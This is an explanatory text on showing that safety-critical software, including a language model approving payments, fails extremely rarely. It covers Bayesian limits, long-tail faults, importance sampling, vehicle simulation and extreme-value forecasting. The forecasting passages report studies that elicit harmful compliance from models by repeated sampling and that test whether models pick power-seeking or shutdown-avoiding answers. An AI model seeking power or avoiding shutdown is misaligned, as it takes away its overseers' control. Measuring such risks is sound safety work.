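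The assumption that different versions of a program fail independently has proved false where researchers could test it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Each version failed, on average, on about 7 inputs in 10,000, often enough to produce data. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can refute independence for ordinary software but cannot confirm it for software that almost never fails.

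One reason versions fail together is that some inputs are hard for all of them, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Suppose the payment company requires two models from different vendors to approve each payment. One request in 100,000 is a forgery that each model has a 50% chance of approving, and the models make no other severe mistakes. Each model therefore fails once in 200,000 requests, and multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in 40 billion. The true rate is 1 in 400,000, even though the models decide independently on each forgery. Adding the second model halves the number of failures, but multiplying the rates gives an estimate 100,000 times too low.

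### What a clean period says about the next one

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to ask what a clean test says about the future. Suppose a system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. If its failure rate is $\lambda$, the chance of that is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. An assessor who began by treating every rate as equally likely now gives the rate $\lambda$ a probability density of $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance that the system survives a further time $t$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over this distribution:

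$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Littlewood and Wright's rule gives the same prediction after a clean record. When $t = t_0$, the chance of no failure is one half. After 1,500 clean days, the payment company has an even chance of another 1,500 without a failure. To be 99% sure of one year without a failure, it would need 99 clean years. An even chance of a billion hours without a failure requires a billion clean hours of testing.

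Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, so Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an assessor would have to believe before a test to be confident after it. Suppose an assessor wants to be 50% confident, after a failure-free test of only a thousand hours, that a system will run for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the assessor must already be 46% confident of this before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

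This result depends on using a smooth family of priors. An assessor might instead believe that the system fails either once in 100 hours or once in a billion hours, and give the better rate a 10% chance. After a thousand hours without failure, that assessor would be more than 99.9% sure of the better rate, but only because they assumed that rates in between are impossible. A system that fails once in 100,000 hours would also have a 99% chance of running for a thousand hours without failure. Without a good reason to exclude such systems, the assessor can't conclude from the thousand hours that the system has the better rate.

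Littlewood and Strigini looked for that reason in other evidence, such as the record of the method used to develop the software. If the method has succeeded on all $n$ previous projects, and the assessor started from ignorance about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing its target. Few developers could show even that record, because they would need to know that each earlier product had achieved the very low failure rate. Combining this evidence with a test without failures helps, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that it would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

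Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message of their original paper still valid 20 years after submitting it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but with so much data, the main doubt is whether the test's automatic checks detect failures. Some requirements had also become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million demands, whereas a newer reactor design proposed for Britain needed 1 in a billion.

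Other writers had attributed to them a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They replied that they had never set one, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can gather. They said they would now put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, and on evidence that software has no faults.

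### When failures have many causes

A system can also fail far too often and yet barely improve when the cause of a failure is fixed. Suppose the payment software has 100,000 hidden weaknesses, each with its own trigger, such as an unusual combination of currency, tax code and invoice layout, that occurs once in a billion decisions. Together they cause an average of one failure in every 10,000 decisions, but repairing one weakness removes only a hundred-thousandth of the risk.

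The four programs in the table each fail once in 10,000 decisions, or about 300 times in a run of 3 million. The table assumes that the company recognises every failure and repairs every weakness perfectly.

| Number of triggers | How often each occurs | Triggers found in 3 million decisions | Failure rate after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 95 | 1 in 200,000 |
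| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 296 | 1 in 10,300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 300 | 1 in 10,030 |

If the software has 100,000 triggers, four years of testing and 300 successful repairs leave it almost exactly as dangerous as before. The company would have to find 99% of the triggers to reach its limit of 1 failure in 1,000,000 decisions. That would take 4.6 billion decisions, or 6,300 years.

Koopman (2018) made this argument about driverless cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, a billion-mile test will reveal each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the same test will reveal only 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01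 million.

Because developers can't find every rare case, a car also has to stay safe in situations it has never encountered. According to Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, robotaxi companies now handle many of those situations by having the car request help from a remote person. That works only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The payment company could have its software refer strange invoices to staff, and use the shadow run to check how often the software would have done so before making a mistake.

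#### Rare faults in IBM software

Koopman's figures are hypothetical, but Edward Adams measured a real case in a 1984 study of nine of IBM's most widely used software products. Adams estimated how long a single user would run the software, on average, before meeting each fault. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, combined those estimates with the number of faults in each class to calculate how many failures each class causes. Averaged over the nine products and grouped into four bands, their results are:

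| Years of use before a fault appears | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 or 5,000 | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 or 500 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 or 50 | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 or 5 | 1.4% | 53.7% |

A third of the faults were 5,000-year faults, but these caused less than 1% of failures. In IBM's products, removing the 1.4% of faults that most often caused failures would have prevented more than half of all failures. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) confuses faults with failures when it concludes from the one-third share that testing can find at most the faults behind two-thirds of failures.

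So the IBM software was much easier to improve, at least at first, than Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise. But to cut the software's failures a thousandfold, a developer would have to remove all the more frequent faults and about seven-eighths of the 5,000-year ones. The repairs would also have to be nearly perfect. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to mistakes programmers had made while repairing earlier ones.

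The 5,000-year figure is for use by one customer. If 5,000 customers run the same product, a given fault of this kind will affect one of them about once a year. A large user base can therefore reveal faults that no single company's trial would.

#### Estimating what has not yet appeared

The payment company can use its log to estimate how much of the risk comes from triggers it hasn't seen. It can do this with the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of triggers that have appeared exactly once divided by the number of decisions.

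To see why this works, let trigger $i$ have a chance $p_i$ of occurring on each decision. The chance that the next decision sets off a trigger that was absent from the first $n$ is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

The number of triggers that appear exactly once in $n$ decisions is, on average,

$$\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Dividing the second sum by $n$ gives almost exactly the first.

If the software has 100,000 triggers, about 299 of them will appear exactly once in 3 million decisions, which gives an estimated failure rate after repairs of 1 in 10,000. The company would learn that its repairs had hardly helped. If the software has 100 triggers, only about 15 will appear exactly once, and the estimate is 1 in 200,000. Both estimates match the rates in the table above.

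After a clean run the estimate is zero, whatever the true failure rate, so it can't replace the zero-failure bound. The company can still apply it to minor mistakes or to the inputs. If 6,000 invoice templates each appeared only once in 3 million requests, about 1 future request in 500 will use a template that did not appear in the run. The estimate assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, so it will be too low if fraudsters invent new tricks after the handover.

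### When a few failures cause most of the loss

So far the payment company has counted only large, irrecoverable payments. It might also want to know the average cost of a wrong payment of any size, to compare the software with its staff. The average measured in a trial will usually be too low if the rarest mistakes are also by far the most expensive.

Suppose the software releases one wrong payment in every 30,000 decisions, so a run of 3 million contains 100 of them. The reviewers note what each would have cost. The true pattern, which the company doesn't know, is:

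| Loss | Share of wrong payments | Contribution to the average | Chance that 100 include at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | $900 | over 99.9% |
| $10,000 | 9% | $900 | over 99.9% |
| $100,000 | 0.9% | $900 | 60% |
| $1 million | 0.09% | $900 | 9% |
| $10 million | 0.01% | $1,000 | 1% |

The true average loss per wrong payment is $4,600. Losses of a million dollars or more account for 41% of it, but there is a 90% chance that the run contains none. In about 86% of runs, the measured average is below $4,600. In the rest it can be far too high, since one $10 million loss among 100 wrong payments adds $100,000 to the average. These errors would average out over many runs, but the company can't rely on that because it will conduct only one.

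Koopman makes the same point with Powerball, an American lottery whose jackpot odds are 1 in 292,201,338. Someone who studied the results of a million tickets would have only a 0.3% chance of seeing a jackpot, the prize that matters most.

Real losses can follow a pattern like the one in the table. *The Long Tail of Disaster* ranks the costliest disasters and finds that the cost roughly halves each time the rank doubles. The costliest disaster cost 1.8 times as much as the second, 4.3 times as much as the fourth and 75 times as much as the 64th. If costs followed the halving rule exactly, the costliest of 100 disasters would account for 19% of their total cost.

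Under that rule, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so every tenfold range of losses adds about the same amount to the average. If losses had no upper limit, the average would be infinite. The company can't lose more than it can pay out, so the average is finite, but it depends on the largest possible loss, which will almost certainly not appear in the trial. The company can set that maximum itself. If it sends every payment above $100,000 to its staff, it removes the bottom two rows of the table, and the trial has a much better chance of measuring the rest.

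### Why society accepts aircraft

People board airliners every day, although nobody showed in advance that a new model would meet the one-in-a-billion limit. If passengers accept that, demanding more evidence for payment software may seem unreasonable.

Before a new airliner enters service, engineers test its components and combine the results in calculations that account for redundancy. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that these calculations can't establish such low failure rates, because tests never reproduce every relevant feature of real flight and redundant parts can fail for a shared reason. Regulators have not asked for a numerical failure rate for software. The DO-178B guidance sets no limit on the rate of software errors, because its drafters had too little confidence in the available ways of estimating one. It prescribes good development practice and documentation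 instead. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary, but sees no evidence that it is enough to guarantee a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

Yet airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer attributes this to experience in service. Manufacturers build many nearly identical aircraft, change their designs slowly and study every failure to improve the next model. Much of the service record of earlier models therefore applies to a new airliner. The industry took decades to build that record, and it learned partly from crashes.

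The same manufacturer can also lose the habits that made its record possible. In January 2024, a panel broke away from a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out bolts. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats such an ordinary mistake as a sign that the company's culture has weakened. Littlewood and Strigini mention that Bell's telephone switches in the United States also had a good record, reportedly meeting a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

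Aviation is therefore a poor precedent for a system without a long history. Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied for their operating records to confirm the predicted failure rates. The payment company is in a similar position if its software relies on a new kind of model that the vendor replaces every six months. Even if the software is as reliable as an airliner, the company has no comparable operating record to confirm it.

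British nuclear regulators dealt with this by not relying on very low software failure rates. Under their guidelines, nobody should assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. At Sizewell B, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the software-based one, which has about 100,000 lines of code. According to Littlewood, the plant originally needed the software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts thought the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

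The payment company could also add a second safeguard, such as holding every large payment for a day while an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file. If these calls stopped nine in ten of the bad payments that the software approves, the software would need a clean run of 150 days instead of 1,500. The company could be 95% confident that the calls stop at least nine in ten if it planted 29 realistic frauds and its employees caught them all.

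## Testing faster than real time and extrapolating from frequent events

The payment company's software could process 3 million requests in days, but the shadow run takes over four years only because requests arrive at 2,000 a day. To avoid the wait, the company can test on archived cases, make dangerous cases more common in the test, extrapolate from milder events or prove part of the program safe, but each approach relies on an assumption to make up for the live requests it did not observe.

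### Replaying cases at machine speed

Butler and Finelli, who calculated that testing a flight computer at its normal speed could take over a million years, made an exception for slow systems. The expected wait for one failure is

$$D = \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

where $R$ is the time needed to test one input, $K$ is the number of inputs the system receives per hour, $t$ is the length of a mission in hours and $P$ is the chance of failure allowed per mission. With a test time of 0.1 seconds and a limit of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission, the waits are:

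| Inputs in real use | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A system that receives one input a month can fail once in about 14 million inputs and still meet the limit. A computer can run that many inputs in 16 days. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails no more often than this takes three times as long, or 48 days without a failure.

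Butler and Finelli thought even these figures were optimistic. Slow systems usually do more work on each input, so they take longer to test. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

At 0.1 seconds per request, the payment company could replay 3 million requests in three and a half days. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each answer, reviewing them all would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's working time. Reviewing only the large payments that the software approved, which are at most 1 request in 100, would take at most 1,000 hours.

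The company's archive from the past five years holds 3.65 million requests, which is enough. It also has an advantage over a shadow run, because most of the frauds that staff approved years ago have since been discovered. But replay assumes that future requests will resemble archived ones, and the fraudsters in the archive were trying to fool people. Replaying the archive ten times wouldn't provide ten times as many tests, since it would add no new requests.

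Replay is harder when the system's action changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad cite Terrosi and colleagues, who recorded simulated runs of a controller and replayed them with a safety monitor switched on. The monitor could prevent an accident in the recording, so they needed a simulator to work out what would happen instead.

### Making dangerous cases more common

Most requests in the archive are harmless, so testers learn little about fraud by replaying them. In importance sampling, a form of rare-event simulation, the tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

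Let $P(x)$ be the true chance that the next request is case $x$, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the software fails on that case and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

Suppose the tester draws case $x$ with a different chance, $q(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$p = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of $\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} f(x)$ over the tester's draws. The tester therefore weights each failure by $P(x)/q(x)$, its true probability divided by its probability in the test, then adds up the weights and divides by the number of cases drawn.

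In the payment example, 1 request in 10,000 is a serious attempt at fraud. The company builds a test of 10,000 requests in which half are fraud attempts:

| | Fraud attempts | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Cases tested | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 20 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 1 in 2.5 million. To see 20 failures among natural requests at that rate, the company would need 50 million decisions, which would take 68 years.

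The weights also show that the test is weak on ordinary requests, where a single failure would have raised the estimate to about 1 in 5,000. The test found no failures in 5,000 ordinary requests, but by the rule of three the failure rate on such requests could still be 3 in 5,000. The test is informative about the cases the company chose to favour, but showing that the rest are safe requires other evidence.

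#### When the model of the world is wrong

This method replaces exposure with the assumption that the tester knows $P(x)$. If fraudsters actually make 1 request in 1,000, the true failure rate is 1 in 250,000, four times the company's limit. Nothing in the test would reveal the mistake, and running more cases would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

The estimate also leaves out any kind of case that the test cannot produce. If every test fraud is a forged invoice, the result gives no evidence about fraudsters who take over a real supplier's email account, however many forgeries the company tries.

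Small errors can multiply when a simulation runs over many steps. If real drivers are 20% more likely than simulated ones to make each of ten successive moves that lead to a crash, the simulation understates the chance of that crash by a factor of about six.

### Importance sampling in vehicle testing

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested driving software in a simulated car with five other vehicles around it on a 2-kilometre stretch of a California motorway. They trained models of human drivers on recorded traffic. Their program then ran thousands of simulations, found the most dangerous ones, made similar conditions more likely and repeated the process. It learned to box in the tested car and speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%.

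Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, but the gain in precision was modest for the rarest events. With 100,000 plain simulations, the estimated chance of such an event was 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14 in a million. Importance sampling gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9 in a million. The gain is far larger in the payment example because the company knows in advance which requests are dangerous.

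O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that the probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, but that the search can still find dangerous situations when it isn't. An engineer looking for faults to fix can therefore use a much cruder simulator than someone who needs a failure rate. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) later applied the approach to a commercial system, Comma AI's OpenPilot, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

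In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. In about 3,500 laps, the system had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed a fault that made the car freeze in a small roundabout only when another vehicle was in a particular position. The developers fixed it.

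The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes the simulation. Simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. At each dangerous moment, the simulator selects the vehicle that most threatens the tested car and makes its risky manoeuvres more likely. A lap's weight is the product, over every step, of the true probability divided by the sampled probability.

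Without the tested car, the simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on real roads in Michigan. This match is reassuring but not an independent check, because the researchers had tuned the simulator to crash data. They had no real data to compare with its traffic density or speeds. They also gave the driving software the true positions of surrounding objects instead of having it interpret camera images, so the estimate leaves out every crash that starts with a failure to detect an object.

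At 3 crashes per thousand miles, plain simulation would also have found a crash about every 330 miles. The result therefore shows that Autoware was far from ready, but it doesn't test how well the method measures the crash rates a safe car would need. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that existing simulations are biased in how road users behave and in which situations arise. It draws on records of real crashes in an attempt to make simulated ones more realistic.

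### Forecasting the worst query

A language model can answer the same request differently each time. A shadow log records only one answer to each request, so if the software would approve a fraudulent request once in 1,000 tries, the log will nearly always show no failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests to measure how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

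In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that a test is too short to contain. They use the small probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability, $p$. This can help predict the behaviour even if it never appears in the test, just as river levels can help predict a flood before one has happened.

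#### How the forecast works

The method has three steps:

1. Estimate $p$ for every query in the test, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to $\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
3. Extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

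The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that pattern in language models, but rely mainly on observing that it often fits.

Suppose a vendor sells the payment software to 1,000 companies, which together face about 73,000 fraud attempts a year. It tests 1,000 realistic attempts and calculates the chance that the software approves each one. The line through the highest scores might give:

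| Number of attempts | Approval chance that one attempt in that number exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Every attempt in the test had at most a tiny chance of success, but within about a year the vendor should expect to see an attempt that succeeds once in 60 tries. A fraudster who found it could send it repeatedly.

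#### Sample sizes and errors

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each, and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from between 100 and 1,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, a method that gives common queries as much influence as extreme ones. The typical errors, averaged on a logarithmic scale, were:

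| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment | 19-fold | 330-fold |

Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 47-fold, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The method gives no margin of error, so a developer can't tell beforehand whether a forecast is close or far off.

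The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. Underestimating is worse than overestimating, since it can lead a company to release a dangerous system.

Those figures mostly concern the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained useful information. The method's prediction for the worst query was typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When no test query had a 50% chance of producing useful information but a query at deployment did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

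They also tested whether a model would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.15. The probabilities were again much larger, so a forecast had less room to be wrong by a large factor.

Answering each query hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability in the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate these probabilities and suggests using the results in the forecast.

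#### When the queries change

The forecast assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test, and that test and live queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the source changes, though they note that adversaries may adapt to a model, as a fraudster would. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much.

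Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query in innocent ways could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be badly wrong even when the source stays the same. The forecast is too low if a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in live use, because the line then describes only the other queries. It is also too low if the true tail curves upwards. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on toxic prompts from real users. For every model, their forecast of the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word was too low.

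If common queries carry no information about rare ones, a better way of fitting the line cannot solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its riskiest cases follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The payment vendor could try this only on kinds of fraud it already knows about, so its forecast would still not cover a hidden invoice phrase that nobody has thought of yet.

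### Near misses

A near miss is an event that almost became a failure. For vehicles, a common measure is time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses 1 second as an example threshold for danger. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists work that used extreme-value theory to estimate how often vehicles collide.

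Suppose the payment software gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and approves anything below 20. A fraud that scores 25 is a near miss. If the company knows how often near misses occur, it can estimate the failure rate as

$$\text{failure rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times \text{failures per near miss}$$

The last term is difficult to estimate. Suppose the shadow run contains 300 near misses and no failures in 3 million decisions. By the rule of three, there could be as many as 1 failure for every 100 near misses. Multiplying that by the near-miss rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a bound of 1 in 1,000,000, the same bound the company would have calculated without counting near misses.

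Counting near misses shortens the run only if the company can get the ratio of near misses to failures from another source, such as a similar system with a long record, or if it assumes that the frequency of scores falls smoothly towards the threshold. That assumption is reasonable for forgeries that vary gradually in quality. It fails when a hidden phrase takes a fraud's score from 95 to 2, because that kind of failure produces no near misses.

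Autoware's results show that success in one situation may be a poor predictor of success in a similar one. In 50 simulated cases, it never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of the 33 cases where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Someone who had measured only its generous safety margins at crosswalks would have expected it to do well elsewhere too.

The choice of measure can also distort the search for failures. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated time to collision from the centre of the car. A vehicle that scrapes the side gets closer to the centre than one that hits the front or back, so the events they counted as most dangerous included many sideswipes, which may not be the most harmful collisions.

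A change that reduces near misses can make a system more dangerous. A car that brakes early and hard stays far from the vehicle in front, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may cause the driver behind to run into it. Similarly, if the payment company retrained its software to give known frauds higher risk scores, there would be fewer near misses, but the software might be no better at recognising new frauds. Near misses are most useful as a warning, because a sudden rise is a good reason to stop and investigate, while a fall is weak evidence that severe failures have become rarer.

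### Proving part of a program safe

Testers can also analyze the program's code to reduce the number of runs they need. Ray and Thakkar point out that sampling alone takes about 3 billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. Their method, DISE, takes fewer because it proves that the program is correct on most of its inputs and samples only the rest.

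One of their examples is a safety monitor that receives a whole number $x$. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, and the monitor can go wrong only if $x$ is at least 50. DISE proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the monitor on a few inputs and records which branches of the code they take.
2. It asks a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, whether every input below 50 takes the same safe branch. The solver proves that it does.
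3. It calculates from the known input frequencies that this covers 99.43% of inputs.
4. It tests inputs of 50 or more, where each run is about 176 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input.

For more complicated programs, DISE keeps dividing the inputs into smaller regions. At each step it chooses either another proof or more sampling, depending on which offers more benefit relative to the effort required. Its final margin of error is the sampling uncertainty plus the total probability of the regions it has neither proved safe nor sampled.

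If $w$ is the share of inputs left after the proofs and $\tau$ is the tolerable failure rate, the number of clean runs needed within the remaining region is about $3w/\tau$. For one failure in a billion, this gives:

| Share of inputs left unproved | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion or less | None |

These figures are calculated, and the confidence sequence that DISE uses would make the runs somewhat longer. In an experiment on a much less reliable program, which met the condition of interest about once in 150 inputs, DISE needed around 520 samples to determine whether the rate was below a given limit. Plain sampling couldn't determine this within 200,000 samples when the limit was close to the true rate.

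The current version of DISE works only on programs that always give the same output for the same input, take whole-number inputs that vary independently, and use arithmetic the solver can handle. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs from a public collection and could evaluate 126. Of the rest, 158 used unsupported features and 147 ran past the time limit. DISE found the exact rate for 59 of the 126, but plain sampling gave a narrower interval than DISE on 62. Proofs help most when failures are rare and confined to a small, identifiable part of the input space.

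This method replaces exposure with the assumption that the tester knows how often each input occurs. The size of the remaining region depends on those frequencies, although a proof that covers every possible input does not. Ray and Thakkar leave the case of uncertain frequencies to future work.

DISE couldn't analyse a language model that approves payments, but a solver might analyse the ordinary code around it. Suppose this code automatically refuses most large payments, and a proof shows that the model can cause a severe failure on only 1 request in 1,000. The company then needs 3,000 clean decisions on those requests instead of 3 million on all requests. But only two such requests arrive each day in a shadow run, so collecting 3,000 still takes 1,500 days. The proof saves time only if the company can generate realistic requests of that kind. It must then assume, again, that its test frauds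 resemble the ones it will meet.

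## Using prior evidence and staged release when the run is too short

Suppose the payment company has already replayed its archive, tested the software on planted frauds and proved part of the surrounding code safe. Under the rule of three, it still needs 3 million clean decisions, the same number as for untested software. With conservative Bayesian inference, the company can count this earlier work as evidence, expressed as the few beliefs about the failure rate that it can defend.

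### Shortening the run with one belief

Suppose the company is 90% confident, before the run, that its software fails at most once in 10 million decisions, a tenth of the tolerable rate. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leaves the company least confident, after a clean run, that the software meets its limit of 1 in 1,000,000. That prior has three features:

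- The 10% of doubt lies just above 1 in 1,000,000. Much worse software would probably have failed during the run, so software barely over the limit is the hardest to rule out.
- The 90% lies at exactly 1 in 10 million, the highest rate the belief allows. Any lower rate would make a clean record more likely, and the record would then raise the company's confidence further.
- No probability lies in between, because software with those rates would meet the limit.

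Write $p_0$ for the tolerable rate, $p_g$ for the lower rate in the company's belief and $\theta$ for its confidence in that belief. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of each rate by the chance that it would produce $n$ clean decisions. The company's confidence that the software meets the limit is then at least

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-p_g)^n}{\theta(1-p_g)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

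$$n \approx \frac{1}{p_0-p_g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right)$$

For 95% confidence, the logarithm is 0.747, and dividing it by 0.0000009 gives about 830,000 decisions. Software that fails once in 10 million decisions would have a 92% chance of completing that many without a failure, and software at the limit would have a 44% chance. A run without failures therefore raises the odds that the software has the lower failure rate from 9:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%.

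The table shows how the length changes with the company's confidence and with the rate it believes in:

| Confidence before the run | Belief: at most 1 in 10 million | Belief: at most 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million (7.8 years) | 10.3 million (14 years) |
| 50% | 3.3 million (4.5 years) | 5.9 million (8.1 years) |
| 75% | 2.1 million (2.8 years) | 3.7 million (5.1 years) |
| 90% | 830,000 (1.1 years) | 1.5 million (2 years) |

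With the first belief, the method requires a shorter run than the rule of three only if the company starts out more than about 56% confident. The belief also prevents the company from concluding that its software fails less than once in 10 million decisions, however long the record. The figures assume independent decisions, and even a small doubt about independence can lengthen the required run or stop the confidence from reaching 95%.

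### The vehicle studies

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question about driverless cars. They kept RAND's benchmark and assumed that a developer aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. A developer that is 90% confident of having achieved this before road testing needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million. A developer that is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

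These calculations are about hypothetical developers and don't show that 90% confidence is justified for any real one. The study concludes that finding evidence for strong enough beliefs "remains an unsolved problem".

The conservative method requires far more miles after a single death. To show a rate below 4.1 deaths per billion miles, an assessor who treats every rate as equally likely then needs 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method needs 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the cars are good. Under its least favourable prior, good cars now have the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, here one in a million billion miles. Cars that safe would almost never have caused the death, so it is strong evidence that the cars are not good.

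The payment company would face the same problem. If it assumes the failure rate is at least 1 in a billion decisions, a single failure raises the total it needs from 830,000 decisions to 7.7 million. If it assumes a minimum of 1 in a trillion, the total is 14.6 million. The company should therefore choose this minimum before the run. It should also log the type of every failure, since Salako and Muhammad found that leaving this out can make even a conservative calculation too optimistic.

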